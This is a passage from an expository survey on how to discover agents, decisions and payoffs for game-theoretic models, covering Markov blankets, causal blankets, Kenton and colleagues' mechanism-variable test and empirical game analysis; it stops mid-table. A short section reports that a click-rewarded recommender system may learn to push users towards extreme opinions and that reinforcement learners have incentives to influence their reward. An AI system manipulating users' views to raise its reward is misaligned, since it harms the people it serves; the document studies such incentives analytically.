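Gunnar Zarncke's Unsupervised Agent Discovery turns the blanket condition into a search. The Foresight Institute's page *Gunnar Zarncke* gives the aim of the project, which was still under way in 2026, as finding agents inside complex systems without assuming them in advance. The procedure has five steps:

1. Discard the variables that hardly ever change.
2. Sort the rest into N clusters, so that variables with high mutual information end up together.
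3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, up to the chosen tolerance. The test looks one step ahead: given a cluster's present sensory, active and internal variables, its next internal values should be independent of the next external ones.
4. If the tests fail, reduce N and return to step 2.
5. Classify the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal. Whatever remains is external.

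Zarncke tried this on simulated data from several very simple controllers in a shared environment. When agents interacted or shared resources, the procedure soon merged them into one. This follows from the condition, because agents that affect each other are not independent, and step 4 enlarges the clusters when the test fails. Game theory is about agents that affect each other, so the method has most trouble with the cases a game theorist cares about. A looser tolerance would keep such agents apart, but it would also accept boundaries that don't enclose an agent.

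The procedure also counted several solar panels in different places as a single agent, because they all responded to the sun in the same way. This is harmless for predicting electricity output but could be a serious error in a game. If tenant B commits to copying the heater, the two switches always match, and the recording is the same as if the landlord controlled both. Yet A and B are still two players with different preferences, and the commitment only works because A could have chosen otherwise.

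Variables that rarely changed also ended up in the wrong group. Zarncke had to remove the simulated controllers' rare states before the classification became useful. This problem is severe in the flat, because at the equilibrium both devices run all the time and the temperature stays at 20 degrees, so step 1 would discard all three variables. It would also discard a fire alarm that has never gone off, although the alarm might be the most important thing in the building.

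Changes in the weather would make the switches show up in the data again, but they introduce another difficulty. Suppose the outdoor temperature is 14, 20 or 26 degrees, equally often, and the tenants' payoffs work as before. At 14 degrees only the heater runs, at 26 only the cooler, and at 20 both. If the table has a column for the weather, then given its value, knowing one switch provides no further information about the other. If nobody recorded the weather, the two switches share about 0.25 bits of information, five times the looser tolerance, and look like parts of one system, as can happen with any unrecorded common cause.

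### Agents that move

So far the agent has stayed in the same columns. But suppose the data is a recording of a lawn, with one column for each small patch, and a grasshopper in the middle hops away from any bird it sees. If the boundary encloses only the middle patch, the grasshopper leaves it at the first hop, and if it also encloses everywhere the grasshopper might land, it always contains some empty grass. Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, credits this argument to Sam Eisenstat. It applies to anything whose path depends on what it senses, which includes almost everything we would want to call an agent. Choosing the boundary after seeing where the grasshopper goes doesn't solve the problem, because conditional independence is a property of the whole probability model, with all its possible outcomes.

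In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Polani, Ikegami and Biehl (2018) use an imagined model of the biosphere to argue that any way of representing agents must allow for three things: agents exchange matter with their surroundings, they move, and they could have turned out differently. A boundary drawn along an agent's actual path doesn't meet the last requirement, because the path would be different in another possible history.

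John Wentworth replied to Demski that the variables in a blanket need not be the columns of the table. They can be quantities computed from the columns, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin. We can know that skin temperature belongs to the boundary without knowing where the grasshopper is. Demski agreed and marked the original post as no longer endorsed. The reply rescues the definition, but it is less helpful to someone with an unlabelled table, who would have to find the formula for "skin" before testing whether it forms a boundary. It is also unclear what it would mean to intervene on such a quantity, since a variable computed from many shifting columns may have no place in the original causal graph.

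Martin Biehl's thesis *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents* (2017) describes agents as patterns in space and time instead of as sets of variables. Under its proposed test, a pattern forms a single whole only if every part makes every other part more probable. A standard example of a moving pattern is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. A glider is a shape of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. The pattern is easy to follow, but no fixed set of cells corresponds to it because it occupies different cells as it moves.

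### Letting the labels change

Jeff Beck gave another answer in the discussion of Demski's post. According to Beck, the definition of a blanket doesn't require it to contain the same elements at all times. But this leaves far too many blankets, because every element has one at every moment, so another criterion is needed to determine which of them mark out objects.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that favours boundaries that give a simple explanation of the data. The algorithm labels every measured element at every moment as environment, boundary or interior, and gives each of these three groups a few hidden variables that summarise what the group is doing. Two rules make the boundary a Markov blanket. The hidden variables of the interior and the environment can't affect each other directly, and no element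 can change from interior to environment without first belonging to the boundary. The algorithm alternates between improving the labels, the hidden variables and the equations that link them. It scores each solution by how well it explains the data, with a penalty for complexity. Because the result depends on the starting point, Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system and kept the solution with the best score.

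They tested it on four simulated systems.

| System | What the algorithm labelled as an object |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle (five hanging balls that pass on a swing) | Usually the moving balls, on whichever side they were |
| Burning fuse | The flame, with boundaries in front and behind |
| Lorenz attractor (a point that circles two centres, switching unpredictably) | The point, while it circled one of the two centres |
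| Particles that form a cell-like cluster | Five objects, including the membrane and the nucleus |

The result on the burning fuse is the best evidence that letting labels change over time solves the problem of movement. Critics of Markov blankets had often used flames as a counterexample, because a flame constantly replaces its matter. In this test, the label moved along the fuse with the flame and vanished when the flame went out. On Newton's cradle, an older method with fixed labels always picked out the middle ball, whatever the balls were doing.

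The other results show that an object in this sense can be very different from a player. In the second most common solution for the cradle, a ball was labelled as the object when it swung on one side and as the environment when it swung on the other. The Lorenz attractor has only one moving point, whose label changed from object to environment and back. In the cell simulation, the algorithm gave the membrane a new object label when it grew rotating arms, and gave the nucleus another when it tightened. These labels are sensible for stages of a process, but a game needs a player who remains the same player after changing shape, because a threat about next month can only deter a player who will still be there next month.

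On some runs with the fuse, the algorithm labelled the burnt part as the object, though those solutions scored worse. Beck and Ramstead also warn that this version is unreliable for prediction, because it treats every nonlinear effect as noise and lets the boundary move independently of what the object is doing.

### Memory and causal blankets

When we apply the blanket condition to a single moment, it can also make a memory look like a leak in the boundary. Suppose tenant A saw this morning whether B had left a bicycle in the cellar, and nothing A now senses or does reveals what A saw. A's memory still matches the state of the cellar. If the bicycle was equally likely to be there or not, the boundary appears to leak one bit, although no information is crossing it. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, object that Markov blankets of this kind forbid such memories, which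 are an uncontroversial part of having a mind.

Taking time into account removes the problem. Beck and Ramstead condition on the boundary's whole history, which includes the moment when A saw the bicycle. Zarncke's test conditions on the present internal state, which includes the memory of seeing it.

Rosas and colleagues build time into the definition. They start from a system already split in two, say tenant A and everything else. They then ask which facts about A's past help to predict the next state of the rest, given the past of the rest. Two histories of A go into the same group if they always lead to the same prediction. For example, if only the position of the heater matters to the world outside A, all histories that end with the heater on belong together, regardless of what A was thinking. The group that A's history falls into is the active variable. The same procedure in the other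 direction gives the sensory variable, and the two variables together form the causal blanket.

This procedure discovers what an agent senses and does instead of requiring the modeller to list it, and it works for systems that never reach a steady state. Rosas and colleagues prove that every two-way split has exactly one causal blanket, apart from differences in naming. This guarantees a single answer for a modeller who already knows where to split the system, but it also means that finding a causal blanket is no evidence that the split was a good one, since even a split through the middle of A's brain has one.

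To compare splits, they measure how strongly the next states of the two parts are related after taking both pasts into account. Suppose two lights always match because a fresh coin toss sets them both each second. Neither light's past helps to predict the other, so the causal blanket is empty and fails to explain the one bit the lights share each second. A high score may mean that the two parts work as one system, or that the recording is too slow. If the flat's sensors took one reading a day, A's reaction to B and B's reaction to A could both fall between two readings and look simultaneous. A low score doesn't show that a split separates an agent from its environment, since the flat and an unrelated flat in another city would score zero.

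### Using one agent to recognise another

The methods above look for a boundary before considering what the thing inside it is doing. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, reverse this order. They train an artificial agent on a task of its own, then use it as a template for recognising agency elsewhere. Their system tries to predict an environment's next state by assuming that an agent like itself is acting there. For each possible action, it predicts the result and how much the supposed agent would value it, and treats actions with highly valued results as more likely. A penalty keeps the system close to its template, so that it can't explain just any movement as something an agent wanted.

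In the experiment, the template agent had learned to collect three items of food on a 15 by 15 grid. The system then watched another agent that had learned to reach the lower-left edge, along with a decoy that moved at random, without being told which was which. Afterwards the system had to play the edge game itself. After 35 episodes, averaged over five runs, it did far better than a random walk and came close to the agent it had watched, so it must have learned from the agent and not from the decoy.

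This is a real but small success at separating purposeful movement from noise. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were favourable: the system could see the whole grid, there was only one real agent, and they picked a template with a similar structure to the agent it had to recognise. The decoy was also easy to tell from the agent. A ball rolling steadily towards the lower-left edge would have been a harder test because its path would look like the agent's, and the experiment doesn't show whether the system could distinguish the two.

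Muppidi's *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference* uses raw images, which are messier than a grid of positions. It treats discovering agents as inferring the hidden actions that would explain how the images change.

### Does the boundary belong to the world or to the model?

Many of the boldest claims about Markov blankets come from work on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. This framework describes anything that keeps itself in existence as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses, and treats the thing's Markov blanket as its boundary. Some writers have used such blankets to say where a mind or a living thing ends.

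Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, accuse this literature of confusing what they call Pearl blankets and Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model that helps scientists make inferences, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a physical boundary in the world. They accept that the mathematics supports Pearl blankets, but argue that it can't establish Friston blankets without extra philosophical premises.

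Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex as an example. A doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make the spinal neurons fire, which moves the leg. If we take the brain's command as internal, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, which are its effect, and the hammer, which is another cause of that effect. The hammer ends up in the patient's boundary for the same reason that B's cooler ended up in the blanket of A's heater. If we take the neurons as internal instead, the blanket changes to include any outside force that could move the leg. They conclude that we have to decide what is inside before we can use the formalism to find the boundary.

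They find the same dependence on modelling choices in a well-known simulation of Friston's, in which a soup of particles seems to form a cell with a membrane. Friston labelled the eight most densely connected particles as internal and computed the Markov blanket from there. He counted electrochemical influences between particles but ignored the simulation's mechanical forces. A finer model can also move the boundary. If we add the tendon between the hammer and the neurons, the hammer no longer directly causes the neurons to fire, so it is no longer part of the blanket.

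This criticism seems right about what a blanket can prove, and it still partly applies to the newer algorithms. Beck and Ramstead don't choose the interior by hand, but they choose what to measure, how many objects to allow and how to penalise complexity. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, turns this dependence on the modeller's choices into a design method by adding requirements, such as what a cup has to do, to the same algorithm. In simulations with weak data, the requirements largely determined which boundary the algorithm found, and in the limit where the data contain no information, they determine it completely.

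Some defenders of blankets make weaker claims than those Bruineberg and colleagues attack. Beck and Ramstead say that a blanket indicates only one possible way to divide a system, and judge a label by whether it makes future observations easier to predict. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between blankets as useful tools and blankets as real boundaries, and think it is a mistake to distinguish sharply between the two. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that the blankets of living things are neither unique nor fixed, and takes this to favour the view that a mind can extend beyond the skull.

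For someone who wants to write down a game, having several boundaries to choose from is not much of an embarrassment, since the right list of players depends on the question anyway. It would be worse if the choice depended on an accident of the recording, such as which forces somebody measured. (Whether any choice of this kind leaves room for agents that are simply there is a separate question.)

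### From a boundary to a player

A good boundary does supply part of a game, the agent's policy. Beck and Ramstead point out that if we know how the sensory and active variables behave over time, we can calculate the probability of each action given earlier inputs. This gives us the policy, at least for the situations that occurred in the data. But the blanket condition treats inside and outside alike, so the same calculation also gives a "policy" for the environment. We therefore can't use it to establish that A is choosing and the weather isn't.

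A game also needs the policies that A could have followed but didn't, and A's preferences among the results. Finding A's boundary provides neither. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) defines perception and action without them, for moving patterns such as gliders. Biehl's thesis says a pattern acts if its next state could have been different in the same surroundings, and Biehl finds that a glider can act in this sense. Neither work defines goals, and inferring them from behaviour is a separate, difficult task.

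Two automatic controllers programmed with the tenants' responses to the outside temperature would produce the same data as the tenants, even in changing weather. A recording of the flat, however long, is therefore not enough to distinguish them. Kenton and colleagues propose checking whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the flat, a tenant who noticed would stop using it on cold days, while a controller would keep switching it on.

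## Testing for agents by changing the consequences of actions

Rewiring the heater is a useful test because it removes a tenant's reason for switching the heater on. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt to such a change. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits the definition, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to plug a pipe doesn't fit, even if it is exactly the right size to stop the water, because it would stay that size if the pipe were wider. The definition depends on what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise, so somebody has to run experiments or at least think them through. But it also works for a tenant with a single switch, whose behaviour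 is too simple for compression-based tests.

### Causal games and mechanism variables

The test produces a game graph, the diagram of a causal game. Circles stand for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities, and each agent has its own colour. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the variable at its start affects the one at its end. An arrow into a square means that the agent sees the variable before choosing. In the flat, arrows run from both switches to the temperature, from the temperature to both tenants' utilities, and from each switch to its owner's utility, because running a device costs money. No arrow joins the two switches, because neither tenant sees the other's choice.

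The game graph shows what the tenants can see and affect, but not how they arrive at their policies. To represent this, the modeller adds a mechanism variable for every ordinary variable, which Kenton and colleagues call an object-level variable. Each mechanism variable stands for the rule governing its object-level variable. The temperature's rule is the formula T = 20 + 2h − 2c, and the heater's rule is A's policy. Rewiring the heater gives the temperature's mechanism variable a new value.

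Arrows between mechanism variables show that one rule depends on another. Causal modellers often assume that there are no such arrows. This is sensible for physical laws, since the way air gets colder with altitude doesn't change when something else does, but it is wrong for agents. In a 2023 essay on agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who runs his sprinkler because it makes his grass greener. If his grass were a type that needs less water, he would water it less. So as well as the arrow from the sprinkler to the grass, there is an arrow from the rule for the grass to the rule for the sprinkler.

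### Changes that agents can and cannot adapt to

Agents know about an intervention on a mechanism variable when they choose their policies, so they can adapt to it. An intervention on an object-level variable comes after they have chosen. For example, if a visitor secretly switches on the heater for an evening, h changes but A's policy does not.

An example from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* shows how much this can matter. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated system then decides whether to hire the worker, using data on their education but not their temperament. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if they are hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working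 one. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university, and the system hires everyone without a degree but would reject anyone who had one.

Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university. If the firm doesn't know, its system rejects the worker, who gets −1.5 on average. If the firm knows before it sets up the system, it realises that the degree is no evidence of temperament. Its average payoff is then 0.5 from hiring and −0.5 from rejecting, so it hires the worker, who gets 3.5.

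When a situation repeats many times, the two kinds of intervention differ in how long they last. One persists through every round, so an agent can learn about it and adapt. The other affects a single round after learning has settled, so the agent is unprepared for it.

### From experiments to a game graph

Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for turning experimental results into a game graph:

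1. Find the arrows. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, and set one of the two to different values. If the other one changes, draw an arrow to it. Do this for every pair in both directions, including mechanism variables, and try every setting of the remaining variables before deciding that there is no arrow.
2. Mark the terminal arrows. Suppose an arrow runs from the rule for W to the rule for V. Cut W off from everything it affects. If V's rule still responds, W matters for its own sake and not just as a means to something else. Then reconnect W, and cut V off from everything that V affects. If the response stops, V was responding because of its consequences. An arrow that passes both checks is terminal.
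3. Label the variables. If a terminal arrow runs from W's rule to V's rule, V is a decision and W is a utility. All remaining variables are chance variables.
4. Find the agents. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows join them, directly or through other decisions and utilities.

In their smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so a mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice or the cheese.

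| Set-up | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Mouse moves as chosen with probability 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Mouse moves as chosen with probability 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

An informed mouse changes its policy when the cheese moves, and also when the ice becomes slippery enough, so the rules governing the cheese and the ice both have arrows to its policy. Only the arrow from the cheese rule is terminal. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would no longer care about slipping, so its position matters only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so it isn't a means to anything else. The procedure labels the mouse's choice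 as a decision, getting the cheese as its utility, and its position as a chance variable.

The last row of the table shows how an experimenter could miss an arrow. The extra ice makes the mouse less successful but doesn't change its best choice, so it still chooses right. Someone who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the ice.

### The test applied to the flat

After the rewiring, the heater cools the flat by 2 degrees, so T = 20 − 2h − 2c. Running the heater lowers A's payoff from −4 to −17 if the cooler is off, and from −16 to −37 if the cooler is on. If tenant A knows about the rewiring, A therefore switches the heater off.

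The rewiring can also change B's policy. If we hold the heater on, B's best response before the rewiring was to run the cooler. Now the heater alone brings the flat down to B's ideal of 18 degrees, so B switches the cooler off and gets 0 instead of −5. If we hold the heater off, the rewiring makes no difference to B, so the procedure has to try different settings of the other variables.

To find out what A cares about, we could restore the wiring and give A a thick jumper, so that A prefers 18 degrees. A then leaves the heater off, so an arrow runs from the rule for A's utility to the rule for the heater, and this arrow is terminal. The arrow from the temperature's rule to the heater's rule is not terminal, because A would stop caring about the wiring if comfort no longer depended on temperature. Changing B's preferences while holding B's policy fixed has no effect on A. Terminal arrows join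 A's switch to A's utility and B's switch to B's utility, but none joins the two pairs, so the procedure returns two agents.

If a landlord controlled both switches, B's preferences would affect the heater directly. Suppose the cooler is off and B starts to prefer 22 degrees. Turning on the heater now raises the tenants' total payoff from −8 to −1, whereas before the change it would have lowered the total to −17. Terminal arrows would join both switches to both utilities, and the procedure would return one agent. If an electrician had wired both devices to the mains, neither switch would respond to anything, and the procedure would return no agents. The procedure can therefore distinguish control by the tenants, control by a landlord and fixed wiring, even when the temperature readings are the same.

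The test can also detect strategic interaction. Suppose A wants 20 degrees instead of 22. A's best response is then to run the heater only when B runs the cooler, so there is an arrow from B's policy to A's. The arrow isn't terminal, because A cares about B's policy only for its effect on the temperature.

### Thermostats and their designers

An ordinary thermostat set to 22 degrees switches the heater on whenever the flat is colder than that. In the rewired flat, this makes the room even colder, so the heater stays on. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because its designers would have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. They say the same of most systems produced by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards.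 A finished policy usually can't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

In an online discussion of the work, a reader asked Kenton and colleagues whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have right answers. One of the team replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. On this view, the reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. The team member also proposed the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt by themselves, such as humans, who don't need to evolve again when they move to a new environment.

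Counting evolution as part of an agent mostly means that someone writing down a game needs to choose a timescale. A threat to do something next month can only influence something that adapts within a month, so it is useless against a thermostat. In a ten-year contest between heating companies, the right player may be the thermostat together with its designers. MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree in their essay. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, for example, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, how many kinds of change it can handle, and how many different goals it can take on.

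*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also requires an agent to adapt when the consequences of its actions change. One of its examples is a robotic gripper that adjusts its policy when part of the gripper becomes less responsive. The gripper passes a limited version of the test without help from its designers, but it might well fail if someone reversed its controls.

### Learning systems with misleading graphs

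Kenton and colleagues' main example of correcting a misleading graph is actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. They model the actor's goal as choosing the action that the critic rates most highly, and the critic's goal as matching its estimates to the real reward.

Suppose the critic correctly estimates the reward for going left as 1 and for going right as 3, so the actor goes right. An experimenter then changes the reward for going left to 5. The actor keeps going right while we hold the critic's estimates fixed, but goes left once the critic can raise its estimate for left to 5. The rule for the environment therefore has an arrow to the critic's policy but none to the actor's. Terminal arrows connect the actor to the critic's rating of the chosen action, and the critic to the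 accuracy of its estimates. No terminal arrow connects these two groups, so the procedure identifies two agents.

A modeller drawing the graph by hand could easily treat the actor as a chance variable and the critic as the only agent. Researchers often use single-agent graphs to work out which variables an AI system has an incentive to control, by looking for paths that lead from its decision through the variable to its utility. In the hand-drawn graph, neither the state of the environment nor the reward lies on such a path, so the system appears to have no incentive to influence them. This is wrong, because influencing them to get more reward is what the system learns to do. The two-agent graph prevents the error, since the single-agent analysis doesn't apply to it. But Kenton and colleagues do not yet have a multi-agent analysis to put in its place. (They also describe a coarser graph with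 the whole system as one agent, which does show the expected incentives.)

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a system that recommends content. If it is rewarded for clicks, it may learn to push people towards extreme opinions that make their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt and co-authors proposed rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. They concluded from their graph that the system would then have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that whether this is true depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions, which changes the system's policy. The system then adapts to how it influences people, so the influence is goal-directed by Kenton and colleagues' definition.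 If the developers get the predictions in some other way, this may not happen. The same game graph fits both cases, and only the mechanism variables distinguish them.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure returns the correct game graph under five assumptions. In plain words, they are:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, joined by the effects of the decisions on the utilities, and different agents' groups are separate.
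2. Whatever rules the experimenter changes, every agent chooses a best response in every situation it could face.
3. An agent with several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way they like, without adding randomness.

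The proof constructs an experiment for every decision. The experimenter sets the rules so that one action gives the agent a payoff of 1 and another gives it 0, then swaps the two payoffs. An agent that always chooses a best response has to switch actions, which reveals the terminal arrow. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also label other variables as decisions.

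The theorem assumes that the world is already a causal game with ideal players, and shows that the procedure can recover the graph of that game. The fourth assumption rules out anything that adapts like an agent without being one. The theorem is therefore a good check that the procedure is consistent with game theory, but we can't use it to decide whether something like an ant colony is an agent.

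Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive, and give an example in which it fails. A human and a robot work together towards what the human wants, which the human knows but the robot has to infer from the human's behaviour. Both have the same utility, so terminal arrows join all their decisions to it, and the procedure returns them as a single agent.

The same would happen to two tenants who valued each other's comfort as much as their own. The procedure would replace them with the landlord, so the resulting model would leave out the risk that the tenants get stuck with both devices running. Kenton and colleagues hope to separate such agents by looking at what each decision-maker knows and remembers, but they leave this to future work.

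The assumption also fails when an agent's decision affects its own utility only through other agents' expectations. Suppose a parent cares only about whether a child's room is tidy, and gives the child dessert only if it is. By the time the parent decides about dessert, the room is already tidy or untidy, so no arrow leads from the dessert to the parent's utility. If we hold the child's policy fixed, the parent has no reason to prefer any rule about dessert, and the procedure labels the dessert a chance variable. Yet the child tidies up because of the parent's rule. Game theorists would find this a serious gap, because many threats and promises work this way.

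### Choosing the variables

The procedure can only use the variables the modeller includes. The original equation for the flat contains only h, c and T. If a modeller runs the procedure on these three, both switches respond to the rule for the temperature, which has no further effects in the model. The procedure therefore classifies the temperature as a utility, connects it to both switches with terminal arrows, and treats the two tenants as one agent, even though they want opposite things. To identify them as two agents, the modeller has to include a separate utility for each tenant, and so must already suspect that there are two.

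Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on the choice of variables, and illustrate this with a thermometer. In a model with variables for the thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision. With the blueprint but without accuracy, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each answer is reasonable in context, since someone did design the blueprint, choose to produce the thermometer and want a good one. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include whatever concerns them, and to use only variables they know how to measure and set.

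MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the original paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism variable. A modeller can describe essentially the same mouse either with mechanism variables or with ordinary variables alone, but the procedure finds an agent only in the first description. Two of them, MacDermott and Everitt, had also worked on the original paper.

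Repetition offers a partial answer. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Its choice and winnings vary from round to round, so these are object-level variables. The machines' odds and the learner's policy carry over between rounds, so these are mechanism variables. The odds affect the winnings, which affect the policy in the next round. Leaving out the individual rounds gives a model with an arrow from the odds to the policy. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) generalises this into a method for deriving such models from a description of the learning process, though not every resulting model contains an agent. The method suits learning algorithms well but is harder to apply to one-off decisions, or to people who rethink their whole policy after a single event.

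MacDermott and colleagues prefer to do without mechanism variables. They measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, then use whichever of these behaviours predicts the system best. In a version of the mouse example where the mouse can see the cheese, a mouse that always moves towards it scores 0.69, the maximum, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. This method gives degrees of goal-directedness, whereas the earlier procedure gives only a yes or a no.

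The new measure loses an advantage of the original test because it considers only how a system behaves in the situations that normally arise. A hard-wired controller that runs the heater on cold days would score as high as a tenant who does the same. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system can appear to pursue a goal that merely correlates with its real one, and suggest that applying their measure after interventions might distinguish the two goals. They leave this for later work, but combining the two methods seems more promising to me than using either one alone.

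### Running the experiments

Even the small flat takes many experiments to test. Its five object-level variables and five mechanism variables make 90 ordered pairs. If every variable had only two settings, the other eight could take 256 combinations of values for each pair, so ruling out every possible arrow could take 90 × 256 = 23,040 comparisons. Kenton and colleagues mention faster procedures for modellers willing to make further assumptions, and a modeller can also merge variables to reduce the number of comparisons.

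Researchers can easily run thousands of comparisons in a computer simulation, but not on a country's tax system, and some mechanism variables, such as a person's preferences, are hard to set at all. In the online discussion, Kenton and colleagues say that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. In their view, the main value of the work is that it makes clear which experiment would show whether a system is an agent, even when nobody can carry it out. The actor-critic example supports this view, since they resolved it by thinking through the experiments.

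### Who knows about the change

A system also has to learn about a change before it can adapt to it. If nobody tells tenant A about the rewiring, A will keep switching the heater on, just as a controller would. A system that fails the test may therefore not be an agent, or it may just not have noticed the change.

In a game, it also matters which other agents know about an intervention. Earlier work on causal games assumed that either all agents or none of them could see an intervention. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows each agent to see a different set of interventions. It proves that every causal intervention is a combination of four basic operations: changing an object-level variable, changing a mechanism variable, adding an object-level variable and removing one. The table applies this to the rewired heater. When only one tenant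 knows about the rewiring, that tenant also knows that the other doesn't.

| Who knows | Heater | Cooler | Temperature | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | On | On | 16 | −37 | −5 |
| Only A | Off | On | 18 | −16 | −1 |
| Only B | On | Off | 18 | −17 | 0 |
| Both | Off | On | 18 | −16 | −1 |

B does best by keeping the secret, because A then cools the flat at A's expense. The table also shows why the procedure holds the other agents' policies fixed. If an experimenter told both tenants about the rewiring and then watched, B would run the cooler as before and seem not to respond to the change.

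Recent tests suggest that AI agents often fail to notice when their environment changes. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) puts agents based on language models into environments whose rules change, and asks them to describe how the environment works before and after the change. In 36.3% of the relevant episodes, the agents gave identical descriptions even though the rules had changed. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6-Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. Many of these agents might have adapted if someone had told them about the change, so an experimenter should test them both with and without an announcement.

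*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) examines whether AI agents working at a computer's command line revise their strategy when the environment changes during a task. This is similar to rewiring the heater, but the experiments cover only simple, hand-picked changes. Success on them doesn't show that an agent would adapt to several changes at once or during a very long task.

### What adapting requires

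A system that passes many versions of the test must know something about its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that does well enough across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. If the agent's policies are always optimal, the model is exact. The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's policies. In principle, someone could work out how A thinks the flat works by recording only how A uses the heater under many different wirings.

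*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result and identifies an exception. An optimal agent that cares only about the immediate outcome of its actions doesn't need to learn how they change the world. Such an agent could still be a player in a one-round game.

Other researchers have built on the definition. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies. For tenant A, part of the map would pair "heater warms" with "on" and "heater cools" with "off". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses causal models to define what an AI system intends, and applies the definition to reinforcement learning agents and language models. The paper assumes that a system uses a causal model of its environment and adapts almost perfectly to changes. It acknowledges that it is unclear how far this is true of language models.

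A game graph does not specify payoffs. It can show that tenant A cares about the temperature, but not whether A wants 21 degrees or 23, and the equilibrium may depend on that preference.

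## Filling in the payoffs from simulations and observed choices

After identifying the agents and their decisions, a modeller still needs to know what each combination of policies leads to and how much each agent values the result. In the flat example, the formula for T gives the result and the tenants' losses give their preferences. In most real situations nobody has either formula. Modellers can often estimate the results by simulation, but they usually have to infer the preferences from what people choose, which is harder.

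### Estimating a game by simulation

Empirical game-theoretic analysis builds a payoff table for a situation that is too complicated to solve on paper but that a computer can simulate. Researchers have applied it to auctions, financial markets, poker and cybersecurity. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, survey two decades of this work. The usual procedure is:

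1. Choose a few policies for each player.
2. Simulate each combination of policies many times.
3. Average each player's payoffs and put the averages in a table.
4. Find an equilibrium of the table.
5. Look for a policy outside the table that does better against this equilibrium. If there is one, add it and return to step 2.

In the main example, three bidders compete in three auctions, one after another. The highest bidder wins each auction and pays their own bid. A simple policy is to bid a fixed fraction of what the next item would add to the value of the items you have already won. If each bidder uses a fraction of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, there are 27 combinations, but only ten are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. Wellman and colleagues simulated each distinct combination 10,000 times. The table gives one bidder's average payoff.

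| Fractions the other two bid | Bidding 0.3 | Bidding 0.5 | Bidding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
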